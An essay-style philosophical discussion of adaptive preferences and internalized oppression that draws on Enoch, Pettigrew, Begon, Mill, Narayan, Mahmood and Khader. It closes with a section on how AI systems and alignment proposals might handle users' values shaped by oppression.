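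Even so, his criterion is of limited use in an argument with the wife herself. If she says the custom is fair, a critic can use the criterion to discount her opinion only by assuming that the custom, or the way people enforce it, is unjust. Enoch points out that we can often rely on clear cases of injustice without a complete theory. Beating a girl for eating is a clear case, but teaching her to wait mainly by praise and example isn't. If the wife's family taught her that way, the critic has to show that the custom is unjust before discounting her view of it. If the critic could convince her of that, she would no longer think the custom fair, and the critic would have no need to discount her view.

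### Pressure and attention

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a paper accepted by *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Pettigrew (2026) asks how unjust pressure produces a preference. He gives examples in a short essay of the same title, published in September on the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2026).

In one example, a woman offers a visitor an ornament because she always wants other people to have what they want. She became like this because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself, and being unselfish was safer than pretending to be, which she might have failed to keep up. In another, a patient agrees to a risky operation because his illness will stop him working, and films, schools and parents have taught him that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew thinks neither person's consent is fully effective,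 although both preferences are genuine.

Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes childless people. Looking after the child changes Holt's mind, and games that once looked dull and repetitive come to seem part of forming a bond. Pettigrew compares this to a story by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, in which a woman reconsiders a daughter-in-law she had found vulgar and decides that she is refreshingly simple. He thinks that if Holt agrees to a second child, the consent will be fully effective, because the preference behind it came from attention to what raising a child is like. Despite the pressure, Holt had both the room to decide what to want and the resources to use it. Threats leave people little room, and a society that hides other ways of thinking leaves them room but not the resources.

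This also explains the pianist's case better than Enoch's own condition does, and it fits the gay activist. It counts against the hungry wife's preference as Pettigrew first described it, since the penalties for refusing the sacrifice led her to prefer it.

But her history might be more like Holt's. Suppose she starts eating last at seventeen to stay out of trouble and finds it humiliating. Over years of watching her sons eat what she has cooked, she gradually comes to see eating last as an act of love. She has attended to the practice as closely as Holt attended to the child. If the choice to have a second child is Holt's own, it is hard to see why the choice to keep eating last isn't this woman's own.

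Pettigrew could reply that everyone around the wife had told her to see love in the custom and that, like the patient who agreed to the operation, she lacked other ways of thinking. But people had presumably also told Holt that raising a child would be wonderful, and the wife did have another way of thinking about the custom, because she once found it humiliating. Fear and attention may both have helped change her mind. An interviewer could ask her when she stopped minding and why, but after fifteen years she may not know.

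## What follows if a value is judged inauthentic

Suppose an interviewer learns that fear, not attention, made the woman stop minding that she eats last, and concludes that her belief in the custom is not fully her own. Even if the interviewer is right and was entitled to judge, that doesn't settle how anyone should treat her. People might use the conclusion to doubt her word that the custom is fair, to give her preference less weight in judging how well off she is, to treat her consent as weaker, to refuse to help her live by the custom, or to override her choice. A researcher can doubt her word without her knowing, but someone who overrides her choice has to stop her from doing what she thinks is right.

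### Her word on what is fair

To doubt her word, a critic need only add that she would have called the custom fair whether or not it was. The critic may not even need to judge her value inauthentic. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) distinguishes "well-being adaptive" preferences, which are a poor guide to a person's own interests, from "justice adaptive" preferences, which are a poor guide to what justice entitles people to.

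A poor widow who gives most of her food to her children may do so knowingly, because she cares more about their health than her own or expects them to support her later. In her circumstances, her preference may be a good guide to her interests. But as with the villagers who no longer complained about walking for water, her contentment doesn't reduce what officials owe her. The fox's rejection of the grapes is a poor guide to his interests, since he would be better off if he wanted them and got them, but nobody owes him grapes. A hostage's fondness for her captor is a poor guide both to her interests and to what she is owed.

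Begon argues that people's rejection of an opportunity is poor evidence about justice if they never had it. Begon judges this by what people of their own time could reasonably expect, so a sixteenth-century peasant's low expectations of health needn't be unreliable evidence, though the same expectations in a twentieth-century widow might be. Begon doesn't require anyone to value the opportunity. A woman who has always had enough to eat can argue that being well fed isn't essential to a good life, but the same claim from a woman who has never had enough can't rule it out for everyone else.

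This is a sensible rule for testimony, but it doesn't justify ignoring her arguments. If the wife points out that her husband ploughs all day and needs more food than she does, her upbringing doesn't affect whether that is a good reason. Officials who have never lived in such a household may also overlook some of what the custom offers her.

A later chapter, *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes two roles that preferences play in theories of justice. They help settle what everyone is entitled to, and they show whether a particular person has freely turned it down. Someone with Down's syndrome may think education is valuable but "not for people like me", because the schools he knows exclude people like him. Begon would count his opinion that education is valuable towards what everyone is entitled to, but wouldn't take his absence from school as proof that society had treated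 him fairly.

None of this implies he can't judge his own good. But Begon also calls such choices nonautonomous, because circumstances have limited them, and accepts that they may sometimes justify state interference. The argument about evidence works without that label, and an official who wants to justify interfering could read too much into it.

### Her welfare

Whether the verdict matters for the wife's welfare depends on what preferences are. On a simple view, Enoch says, they are like itches. An itch gives someone a reason to scratch, no matter what caused it. If preferences work the same way, satisfying the wife's preference benefits her as much as satisfying other people's preferences benefits them. Preferences might instead be judgments that something is worth having, in which case their history could matter more. But then, Enoch suggests, a theory of welfare might as well be based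 directly on what is worth having.

He relies instead on the value of living autonomously. When the wife goes hungry again because of a preference produced by injustice, her choice doesn't add that kind of value to her life. This discount is modest, because her pride, her neighbours' respect and her pleasure in her sons' health may all still be good for her. Her exhaustion is bad for her regardless of where her preference came from.

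### Her consent and her requests for help

Enoch returns to the teenager who gave up composing for philosophy, and imagines that she lets someone take her musical instruments. If she gave up composing because she lacked talent, taking them isn't theft. If she gave up because someone lied to her about her prospects, her permission may not have full force, even if the person who takes the instruments had nothing to do with the lie. Similarly, a husband who eats his wife's share can't fully justify it by saying that she offered it.

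That conclusion is about what the husband may do, not what outsiders may do to her. It also requires the premise that the injustice shaped this particular consent. Without that premise, a surgeon could disregard her agreement to an operation and a bank could disregard her signature, so she would lose legal powers because others had treated her unjustly.

Critics can often make their point without claiming that a person's consent is weak. Enoch observes that people usually consent to one thing rather than another. A Mormon woman who becomes a third wife rather than stay single may give valid consent to the marriage without agreeing to live in a community where those are her only choices.

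Refusing to help is different again. Enoch thinks we should sometimes help a friend with a rather foolish project because it is part of the life he is making for himself, but that we have less reason to help if he wants it only because others treated him unjustly. Suppose a clinic gives food parcels to anaemic women, and the wife asks it to give hers to her husband. If the clinic refuses, she can still give him the food at home, so she keeps her choice.

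To refuse her request because her preference is inauthentic, the clinic would need to show that its reason for helping depended on the preference being her own, and that it had no other good reason to agree. One such reason is that she might stop coming if it refused. If the clinic had agreed when a monk asked to give his parcel away, it would also have to explain why her case is different. The simplest reason to refuse is that the parcels are for people with anaemia, which applies whether or not her values are authentic.

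### Mill and the Mormons

Overriding a choice needs far more justification, as Mill's discussion of Mormon polygamy shows. *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (Mill 1859), replies to what Mill called the language of persecution in the British press. A mob had killed the Mormons' founder, and others had driven his followers into the desert. Many people in Britain now said it would be right, though not convenient, to send an expedition to make them conform. One writer proposed a "civilizade" instead of a crusade.

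Mill thought Mormon polygamy violated the principle of liberty and called it "a mere riveting of the chains of one half of the community". But he denied that any community has "a right to force another to be civilised". He thought outsiders should tolerate the practice as long as the Mormons left other nations alone and let anyone who was dissatisfied leave. It also mattered to him that the wives had not asked outsiders for help. He thought other countries could refuse to recognise plural marriages, and critics could send missionaries to preach against polygamy.

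Their consent is important to his argument. Turner, in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, summarizes Mill's principle as letting society consider coercing rational adults only when there is a risk of nonconsensual harm to others, and never for their own good. If a third wife consents, her husband isn't harming her against her will. But if her consent is defective, he may be, and Mill's principle could then allow a law against him.

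Enoch's complaint that Mill didn't ask what had shaped the women's wills is therefore a problem for Mill by his own standards. Mill's safeguards are least useful to the women whose consent is most doubtful, because a girl who learns that marriage is the one thing she needs may grow into a woman who would never leave, even if she were free to, and would never think of asking for help.

Mill's defender can reply that Mill called plural marriage only as voluntary as any other kind, and that this was weak praise because he thought so badly of ordinary marriage. Enoch accepts that Mill may have been attacking Christian monogamy here more than excusing polygamy. On that reading, anyone who wants to send troops to Utah because girls there learn that they must marry has to explain why the same teaching in England wouldn't justify sending troops there too.

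The defender can add that Mill was arguing against an invasion by strangers thousands of miles away, which one can oppose while still thinking the women's consent badly flawed. This is a good answer to the British newspapers, but it is less useful against the government in Washington, since Utah was a United States territory. Mill was probably right about the expedition, but his argument relies too heavily on the word "voluntary".

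### What still protects her choice

Enoch holds that we normally have reason to leave people's choices alone, even bad ones, because people are living by their own commitments. He concludes that this reason weakens, and may disappear, when injustice has shaped the choice, and he calls this conclusion dangerous. He doubts that anyone respects a woman by deferring to preferences that her oppressors implanted in her.

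Even when judging a value inauthentic removes a reason against interference, interference still needs an independent reason in its favor. A doctor who learns that her patient isn't allergic to penicillin has one less reason not to prescribe it, but she has no reason to prescribe it unless the patient has an infection. In the wife's case, the independent reason might be that hunger is making her ill.

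Other reasons against interfering remain. Overriding the wife's choice would take away her sovereignty over what she eats. Enoch returned to sovereignty in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022). Interventions are also often expensive and only partly successful, and officials may misjudge how a woman came to hold her values, so a state may do better to protect people's choices in general, including some that aren't autonomous. People who disagree deeply about justice also have to live together, which can require compromise. Enoch adds that caution doesn't always favour doing nothing, since leaving a woman alone is also risky if she is close to starving and nobody can tell why she chose to eat so little.

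Because all these reasons still hold, Enoch's conclusion is less dangerous than it sounds. A Mormon woman who tells strangers to stay out of her marriage is mainly claiming the right to make the final decisions about it, and Enoch accepts that claim. She loses only the further argument that they should stay out because the marriage expresses commitments that are fully her own, though that argument could have decided a close case.

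### Taking options away and adding them

An intervention can also harm the woman it is supposed to help. Suppose she became a third wife because single women in her community have no income and no standing. If the state dissolves the marriage, she loses her home and faces the same conditions that led her to marry. The same law also applies to her neighbour, who might have married out of conviction. Congress eventually suppressed polygamy in Utah, and in 1887 it also took the vote away from every woman in the territory, whether or not she was in a plural marriage.

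Enoch objects to taking away the best of a woman's bad options, and he sees some value in her actively choosing that option rather than merely ending up with it. But he allows that fighting an oppressive system may sometimes require taking such options away. Doing so could help some people who would otherwise take them. For example, a man who would duel only to avoid disgrace may welcome a ban on duelling because it gives him an excuse to refuse. A man who believes in duelling doesn't get this benefit, and a woman who sincerely believes in eating last wouldn't get it from a ban on that practice.

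Adding options avoids most of these difficulties. Enoch suggests that the state may have a standing duty to provide the conditions for an autonomous life, including an adequate range of options. If so, the state has already failed in that duty by the time the wife is deciding whether to go hungry. It could help her to earn an income, offer her somewhere to live if her in-laws throw her out, or provide a midday meal at her workplace, where nobody from home can see her eat. It could do all this without finding out whether she believes in the custom, fears her mother-in-law or is mistaken about nutrition.

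Mill could have supported this as well. Freedom to leave is of little use to a woman in the desert with four children and no money, and offering to pay their fare would not force anyone to be civilised.

Begon thinks that new options are enough for people who would already choose differently if they could, and that these people should help decide what the options are. A disabled woman who stays away from university because it excludes disabled people needs a university she can use. But if she has come to believe that university isn't for people like her, she may not apply even to one she can use. Begon suggests that discussion and consciousness-raising may also be necessary in such cases. Both try to change her values but leave her free to disagree, as Mill's missionaries would have.

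Adding options isn't entirely neutral either. If most wives in the village begin to eat with their husbands, a woman who still waits until her husband has eaten may lose the admiration she used to get. That is a loss to her, but other women have no duty to keep eating last for her sake. With a wage, a refuge and a good lunch, she can keep the custom without going hungry.

The table lists what each use of the verdict requires beyond the verdict itself.

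| Use | Extra premise | How demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Doubting her word that the custom is fair | She would call it fair whether or not it was | Low, and often possible without the verdict |
| Counting her preference for less in judging her welfare | The history of a preference affects how much she gains from acting on it | Moderate, because theories of welfare disagree |
| Treating her consent as weaker | Injustice shaped this particular consent | Fairly high, because it limits what she can authorize |
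| Refusing to accommodate her preference | The reason to help depended on the preference being her own, and no other reason to help is strong enough | Moderate, because she can still act on it herself |
| Overriding her choice | An independent reason to interfere outweighs her sovereignty, the costs and the risk of error | Very high |

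## Outsiders' arrogance and ways to check their judgment

People who judge that a woman's values are not her own have usually never lived as she does. They may be philosophers in Boston, aid workers, or reformers from her own capital, and she can fairly ask what qualifies them. Critics complain that such outsiders misread the practice they object to, and that nobody can prove them wrong because they treat her denial as a symptom. Critics also say that outsiders exempt their own values from the suspicion they apply to hers, and that their doubts harm her. Better fieldwork could correct the misreading, but even an accurate diagnosis might be harmful.

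### Misreading the practice

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two ways Western feminists tend to imagine women elsewhere. They picture either a "prisoner of patriarchy", who wears a veil only because someone forces her to, or a "dupe of patriarchy", who wears it because she accepts everything her culture tells her. Narayan thinks most women are neither, and her main example is the Pirzada women, who live in purdah, or seclusion from unrelated men, around a Sufi shrine in Delhi.

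These women had plenty of complaints about the burqa. It made them giddy in hot weather, they tripped into drains because they couldn't see properly, and they joked that it made them look like water buffaloes. They knew that purdah had limited their schooling, and called themselves "frogs in a well". But they also had reasons to wear it. Many would have felt uncomfortable without the burqa, and they cared about their reputations and the approval of their elders. Some enjoyed being able to go out in their old housework clothes. Others told their husbands they were going to the bazaar and went to the cinema instead, knowing their husbands wouldn't recognize them in the street.

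Narayan calls this bargaining with patriarchy. A woman accepts a bundle of things she wants and things she doesn't because she lacks the power to separate them. The wife who eats last may likewise value feeding her sons first and being a respected wife, but not want to go hungry. An outsider who asks only whether she endorses the custom will miss this. Narayan's evidence counts strongly against the idea that women in purdah are generally dupes, but it doesn't settle whether some are, since a woman can laugh at the burqa and still believe she matters less than her husband.

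The anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied women who seemed to want everything a devout life involved. From 1995 to 1997 she did fieldwork in five Cairo mosques where women taught one another scripture and pious conduct. Mahmood (2006) explains in *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* that Egyptian women had never before held such lessons in large numbers, and that the government monitored them. She got to know four working women in their thirties. None came from a devout family, and some had fought their relatives to become devout.

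One of them, Amal, was confident and outspoken. She used to think it would be hypocritical to act shy, as she believed God required, when she didn't feel shy. Then she read a verse in the Quran about a woman who walks shyly towards Moses, and decided she could act shy until she felt it. Her friend Nama said the same of the veil. At first a woman is embarrassed to wear it, and people tell her she will never find a husband, but in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

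Amal practises a submissive virtue until it feels natural, which sounds very like internalization. Mahmood replies that Amal does this deliberately, following an account of virtue that goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people become brave by doing brave things. In Elster's terms this is character planning, because Amal is aware of the change. Mahmood concludes that people can exercise agency by living up to a norm as well as by resisting it.

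That seems right, though it doesn't explain why Amal wanted to be shy. These women had also chosen to attend the lessons, sometimes against their families' wishes. They are more like the engineer in Oslo who joined a strict church than like a village wife who has never met anyone who lives differently.

Mahmood also shows that sympathetic outsiders can fail to listen. Scholars explained that so many educated Egyptian women had taken up the veil because it deterred harassment on buses, saved money on clothes or expressed a protest against Western values. They paid little attention to modesty and piety, the reasons many of the women gave. Someone who insists that a veiled woman must be acting strategically also disbelieves her, though less insultingly than someone who calls her a dupe.

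Misreadings can have serious political consequences. In a November 2001 radio address, Laura Bush said that the American war in Afghanistan was also a fight for women's rights and dignity. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod objected to this justification in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002). She points out that many Pashtun women had worn the burqa before the Taliban forced it on all women. An earlier anthropologist had called it "portable seclusion", because a woman could go out in it and still be respectable. It was therefore unsurprising that many women kept wearing it after the Taliban fell.

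Abu-Lughod's later book, *Do Muslim Women Need Saving?*, draws on her work in Egypt. The Cairo Review's *Saving Muslim Women* quotes her view that people should look at the economic policies, class politics and military interventions that make Muslim women's lives hard. When Abu-Lughod asked Zaynab, an old friend in an Egyptian village, who oppressed women, Zaynab blamed the government for not caring whether people had work. Someone can share a woman's religion and still be an outsider. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of the book, Abu-Lughod thinks that even Islamic feminists imagine village women in terms that hardly fit their lives.

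Still, people can use a true claim for a bad purpose. The Taliban wronged girls by keeping them out of school, regardless of who said so or why. Abu-Lughod shows that outsiders chose the wrong evidence when they treated a garment as proof of what the women wearing it believed.

### When denial counts as a symptom

Suppose an aid worker tells a wife that she has internalized her oppression, and the wife says she hasn't. Her denial doesn't support the aid worker's claim, because she would probably deny it whether or not it was true.

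Suppose 95 of every 100 women who have internalized their oppression would deny it, and so would 95 of every 100 who haven't. A denial is then no evidence either way, and the aid worker should be as confident in her diagnosis as she was before she asked. If women who haven't internalized their oppression are slightly more likely to deny it, a denial is slight evidence against her diagnosis. A denial could support the diagnosis only if women who have internalized their oppression were more likely to deny it than women who haven't, and she would need evidence of that.

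Sometimes an outsider who says the wife has false consciousness means only that she has the wrong politics. Marxists who enforced a party line used the term this way. It would be more honest for the outsider to say "I disagree with you", which invites her to reply.

The aid worker can say beforehand what would change her mind, so that the wife has a way to prove her wrong. She might promise to withdraw her diagnosis if the wife defends the custom in private, keeps it while her husband is away, and still keeps it after a year of earning her own money.

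The charge of arrogance can become as hard to refute as the charge of false consciousness. If every doubt about another society's customs counts as imperialism, no evidence of harm could justify doubting them. Women who criticize their own society's customs suffer most from this, because their opponents can dismiss them as Westernized. A wife who accepts a custom may have a sister who hates it, and the sister deserves a hearing too.

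### From some women to all women

Dular and Ward object to a form of argument that they call the Internalized Oppression Worry. In its simplest form, it runs:

1. Some women have internalized sexist oppression.
2. Therefore women are not capable of autonomy.

The conclusion doesn't follow without evidence that most women have internalized oppression and that this has damaged their ability to run their lives, not just one of their opinions. Dular and Ward say that philosophers who argue this way don't provide this evidence.

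The prevalence of internalized oppression matters even when an interviewer judges each woman separately. If it is uncommon, she can judge most women correctly and still be wrong about most of those she diagnoses. Suppose that 10 of every 100 women who eat last have internalized a low opinion of themselves, and that the interviewer judges four out of five women correctly, both among those who have and among those who haven't. She will identify eight of the ten, but will also wrongly diagnose 18 of the other 90, so 18 of her 26 diagnoses will be wrong.

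Not all of Dular and Ward's targets make this mistake. Stoljar claims that preferences influenced by oppressive norms can't be autonomous, but that doesn't imply anything about how many women have them. Dular and Ward's criticism works better against the philosopher Jason Stanley, who argued in *How Propaganda Works* (2015) that oppressed groups come to accept an ideology of their own inferiority because dominant groups control the public story. Dular and Ward reply that oppressed people have their own accounts of their situation, which outsiders seldom hear. The high average self-esteem of Black Americans is also some evidence against Stanley's view. But he proposes a mechanism, so he isn't arguing from the mere existence of internalized oppression.

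Dular and Ward focus more on how such arguments affect people. We learn to trust our own judgment partly because other people trust it. Someone who keeps hearing that people like her don't know their own interests may come to doubt herself. On several theories, a person needs self-trust to be autonomous, so the diagnosis could help cause the lack of autonomy it describes.

Saying that someone has internalized her oppression can also change how other people see her. They may give her less credibility on the subject she knows best, and more to people who have never experienced it. They may treat her like a child, who has rights but must be controlled by others. They may overlook her resistance, as slaveholders did when enslaved people broke tools on purpose and passed it off as clumsiness. Dular and Ward compare this to a protection racket, in which dominant groups create oppressive norms and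 then offer to rescue the people who have supposedly absorbed them. Meanwhile, the public discusses the victims' psychology instead of the violence and discrimination they face.

Their most concrete example comes from medicine. Transgender patients have often had to convince doctors that their identity is stable and that nothing else explains it. Dular and Ward quote an autistic person who had waited almost two years for treatment and feared that mentioning doubts to a doctor might affect it. A careful doctor would want to hear about those doubts, but the demand for proof gave the patient a reason to hide them. The village wife could be in the same position. If she sometimes resents her husband's third helping, she won't tell an aid worker who would take it as proof that her values aren't her own.

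There is less evidence for the other harms. Dular and Ward cite no study in which a philosopher's argument lowered anyone's confidence, and they say that attempts to erode oppressed people's self-trust fail. They also generalize about groups, writing that "the dominant are the real villains and the oppressed their own saviors". And a claim can be true even if it does harm. Dular and Ward accept that other considerations could outweigh the harms. But even a consideration that can be outweighed is enough to show that someone who says in public that a whole group can't judge its own interests should have much better evidence than someone with a private suspicion about one person.

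### Lukes's defence of the idea

Outsiders who never question contentment will miss some of the most effective uses of power. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) discusses the political scientist Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built, did not do so until 1962. The company hardly had to oppose controls, because its reputation for power was enough to keep the subject off the agenda. Lukes thinks we may assume that people would rather not breathe poison, even when they haven't said so, if they can have clean air without losing their jobs.

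He denies that this is paternalist. By false consciousness he means the result of what he calls "the power to mislead", and he doesn't claim that critics have access to truths that other people can't reach. Tobacco companies, for instance, misled smokers about cancer for decades. A historian who says so is accusing the companies, using evidence from their files, and isn't claiming to be wiser than the smokers were. Her discovery also doesn't give her any right to run the smokers' lives.

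This is a good defence wherever somebody has misled people or kept a subject out of discussion. It works less well for values that people endorse. The people of Gary had failed to campaign against smoke, which is very different from believing in it. The wife's mother may have taught her the custom sincerely, without telling her anything false about food or how other families live. Lukes could say she was misled about what a wife owes her husband, but he would first have to show that the custom is wrong.

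### Applying the suspicion to liberal values

Imagine a thirty-eight-year-old lawyer in New York who works eighty hours a week and has put off having children. She says she loves her life. A conservative pastor thinks she has internalized her employers' values. Her school and university taught her that a woman without a career has wasted her talents, the partners in her firm grow rich from her long hours, and her friends would pity her if she resigned. She is always tired. If she tells him he is wrong, he says her disagreement only shows how deeply she has absorbed those values.

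In *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989), the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon saw a difficulty with discrediting people's views by explaining where they came from. If feminism and antifeminism are both responses to women's situation, she asked, how can anyone discredit antifeminist women this way without discrediting feminists too?

One answer is that the wife's norm sustains an injustice and the lawyer's doesn't. The pastor would deny both claims, and many Marxists would agree with him about the lawyer's. A feminist may well win this argument, but it is a moral argument, and the pastor is entitled to make one too.

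Some mistakes don't depend on whose morality is right. Leiter's *How Are Ideologies False?* separates mistakes about what is intrinsically in one's interest from mistakes about how to get it. If the lawyer is working these hours in order to retire at forty-five, but spends everything she earns, arithmetic shows her plan will fail. If the wife goes hungry for her children's sake, a midwife can tell her that anaemia would endanger her next baby. The pastor and the feminist could both accept these corrections, but they can't settle in the same way whether a career or a self-denying marriage is worth having.

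Another way to break the tie is to ask what would happen to each woman if she changed her mind, and whether she has been able to learn how other people live. The lawyer would lose her salary and some of her friends, while the wife might lose her home and her children. The wife's endorsement is therefore weaker evidence of what she would value without the threat, though she may still mean it.

This test doesn't always favour liberals. A junior doctor may say that eighty-hour weeks are noble, and a rich churchgoer who has lived in three countries may say that wives should obey their husbands. There is more reason to doubt the doctor's word, because his visa depends on his hospital.

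Outsiders may also be poor judges of the pressures in their own societies. Narayan suggests that people see blatant oppression more clearly than subtle oppression. Some women she knew in India gave in to strong pressure to accept an arranged marriage, and she thinks they had a realistic idea of what they were agreeing to. People also flatter the powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaveholders never learned to govern their passions because nobody on a plantation could speak frankly to them. Similarly, an official whose budget pays for a village's food should expect people there to agree with him.

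### Asking the people concerned

The obvious check on an outsider's judgment is to ask the wife whether she accepts the diagnosis. Her answer may be unreliable while her in-laws can punish her for it, so some theorists ask what she would say if she were free. Geuss, setting out the Frankfurt School's method, held that a critical theory needs the free assent of the people it describes. They would have to agree, with enough knowledge and without coercion, that they had been deluded. Lukes, in the 1974 essay that opens *Power*, likewise lets subordinate people identify their own interests by choosing independently of those who have power over them.

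This is much better than Lukács's theory, which allowed no worker's disagreement to count as evidence against it. But in practice the critic usually acts on a guess about what the wife would say. If she later has money, safety and information and still rejects the diagnosis, the critic can reply, as Marcuse could, that she isn't free enough yet.

The critic and the wife could prevent this by agreeing on the conditions in advance. These might include an income she controls, a safe place to live, and two years among both women who keep the custom and women who have given it up. If she still believed in the custom at the end, the critic would have to accept that the diagnosis had failed.

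If the wife agreed with the critic instead, her agreement would be harder to interpret than it seems. People who leave a strict church often say they were brainwashed, and people who join one often say they were lost before. Both may be sincere, because people judge their former values by their current ones. The wife's agreement would be good evidence that she had been afraid or misinformed, since she can remember that, but weaker evidence that her old value had never been her own.

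### Consciousness-raising

People can also make the discovery for themselves. In the late 1960s American feminists began meeting in small groups to talk about their own lives, which they called consciousness-raising. A woman might arrive thinking she shouted at her husband about the washing-up because she had a bad temper, and then hear six others describe the same quarrel. It was unlikely that bad temper explained all seven quarrels, so she had reason to look for a cause that the marriages shared. MacKinnon regarded this as feminism's own method, because women learn about their situation by comparing their experiences, without having to take a theory from someone else.

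Bartky wrote that a feminist becomes aware of the same things as other people, but in a different way. She admitted that this can be bewildering, because a woman who realizes that what is happening isn't what it seems often can't tell what is really happening.

A group can also be wrong about women outside it. Mahmood recalls that in the 1970s white middle-class feminists called for an end to the nuclear family, which they saw as a main source of women's oppression. Black and Native American feminists answered that slavery and genocide had broken up their families, and that freedom for them meant being able to form families. The white feminists may have described their own marriages accurately, but they were wrong to treat them as typical.

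The mosque lessons in Cairo worked much like consciousness-raising. Women met, talked about how to live and helped one another change what they wanted. Amal learned to be shyer, while many American women learned to be less shy. All of them could say they had discovered something about themselves, and one woman's sense of discovery doesn't prove another's wrong.

A sceptic may therefore say that such groups simply re-educate their members. Whether that is fair depends on how the group treats people who disagree. If a woman says that she is happily married and the others tell her that she isn't ready to face the truth, they are treating her disagreement as a symptom. It is more encouraging if she can check what they tell her, argue with them, hear the other side and leave without losing her friends. It also helps if her new opinion survives a few years away from the group. But two women could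 both go through a process this fair and reach opposite beliefs about marriage.

### Khader's presumption and deliberation

Khader's safeguards are for people who have to act before such questions are settled. She asks development workers to presume that people generally seek their own basic flourishing. If a woman seems to be acting against hers, they should first look for an obstacle or trade-off they have missed. Dular and Ward give philosophers similar advice. Khader also holds that suspecting someone of having an adaptive preference is a reason to talk to her, and that the people concerned should help decide what counts as flourishing and what ought to change.

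Such conversations can turn up things that outsiders don't know. In 1997 women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara announced that they would stop cutting their daughters' genitals, after taking part in an education programme run by Tostan. Demba Diawara, a religious leader from another village, saw that no village could easily stop alone, because families found husbands for their daughters in neighbouring villages. He walked from village to village to talk to relatives, and the next year thirteen villages gave up the practice together. An outsider who thought that every mother continued cutting because she believed in it would have missed how much the marriage market kept it going.

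Inequalities between people can affect who speaks in a discussion. At a village meeting, a wife may say nothing after her mother-in-law speaks first. Separate, private conversations would help, although the people running them often also control the money.

The presumption works well for a woman who is trapped or making a trade-off, because it prompts the outsider to ask what stands in her way. It works less well for the wife who believes in going without, because she may not think that her own flourishing matters most. An outsider who is sure that she must really want to eat more has stopped listening to her, as Barnes complained that non-disabled people do when they assume that disabled people must want to be cured. Khader means the presumption only as a starting point, so the wife can argue against it.

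Suppose an aid worker spends several weeks talking with a woman who gives up food for her husband. The aid worker tells her about anaemia, and the woman explains what the sacrifice means to her. They agree that the woman should have iron tablets and a meal at work, and that nobody should punish her for eating. The woman still says that a good wife goes without when her husband wants more, and the aid worker still thinks the woman would say something else if she had grown up elsewhere. The aid worker may be right, but the woman can say the same about the aid worker's views.

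## AI systems as judges of people's values

The aid worker had several weeks to get to know one woman. A chatbot may talk to hundreds of thousands of people a day, mostly for a few minutes each, and some of them want advice on how to live. Its developers have to decide how it should respond when a user sincerely values something that seems bad for her.

Developers face a similar question earlier, when they train the system. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people chose. If oppression has shaped some of those choices, developers can train on them anyway or try to correct them, which requires judging which ones are mistaken.

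### Which preferences should an AI system serve?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people want, or as the systems ought to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, uses adaptive preferences to show that these aims can conflict. He considers a system that infers people's preferences from their behaviour and helps satisfy them. One of his objections to it is Sen's point that deprived people may learn to want less. A system that served those preferences would act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

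Suppose a family lets an AI system plan its meals, and the system learns each person's tastes from what they have eaten. If the wife has been eating small portions and leftovers, the system would infer that she likes them and order less food for her. Its records would be the same whatever her reasons for eating that way. As Gabriel points out, many different sets of preferences can fit the same behaviour.

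Designers could tell an AI system to serve the preferences a person would have if she were rational and informed. Gabriel replies that they would then have to apply "a corrective lens" to what they observed, and that an informed person can still want things that harm her. He thinks it would be better to serve people's interests, because most people agree that health and nutrition are part of a good life. But interests don't settle what one person owes another. He concludes that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

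That is a sensible aim for a product whose users have very different beliefs. But if oppression can make a wife's endorsement of a custom unreliable, it can also make her endorsement of a principle unreliable.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether experts or the people affected should choose an AI system's norms. One argument for asking the people affected is that they know best what is good for them, a claim that the idea of adaptive preferences calls into question. Another is that experts who build their own values into a system may illegitimately coerce its users. This second argument doesn't depend on users being right about their own good, but Steingrüber and Baum note that its defenders must first show that a system's design can coerce anyone. They suspect that it would be best to combine expert judgment with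 public participation.

### A floor, flourishing or limits on influence

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop treating people's combined preferences as the target. They propose that every system should at least be competent at the user's task while staying accurate, honest and within the law. Beyond this minimum, systems could adapt to many different values. They also forbid deceiving people for their own good. The meal planner would have to tell the wife the truth about anaemia, and couldn't exaggerate the danger to frighten her into eating.

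This protects her from lies, but it gives little guidance about her values. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines what counts as competent help, so if her goal is to feed her husband well at her own expense, a competent planner might help her do it. They also discuss a 2025 proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards. They object that people whose values violate the floor would negotiate too. In a negotiation in her village, the wife might also not dare to disagree with her in-laws.

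Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but worry that this could become paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes a system to help her live up to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. A man who wants to stop shouting at his children could ask for consented guidance.

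If a wife's higher goal is obedience, the AI system would make her better at obeying. If the developers ruled this out because obedience isn't flourishing, they would be imposing their own goal. Laukkonen and colleagues face the same difficulty Frankfurt had with cases of deep oppression, because oppression may have shaped the higher goals too.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the fact that AI systems change what people want, whether or not anyone intends it. They cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes people's preferences about care and obedience. They would let a system influence people only within limits. One limit concerns inner coherence. At each step, the designers would estimate how much a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values conflict with one another. The designers would add up these estimates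 over time, perhaps giving later conflict less weight, and forbid the system to exceed a fixed total.

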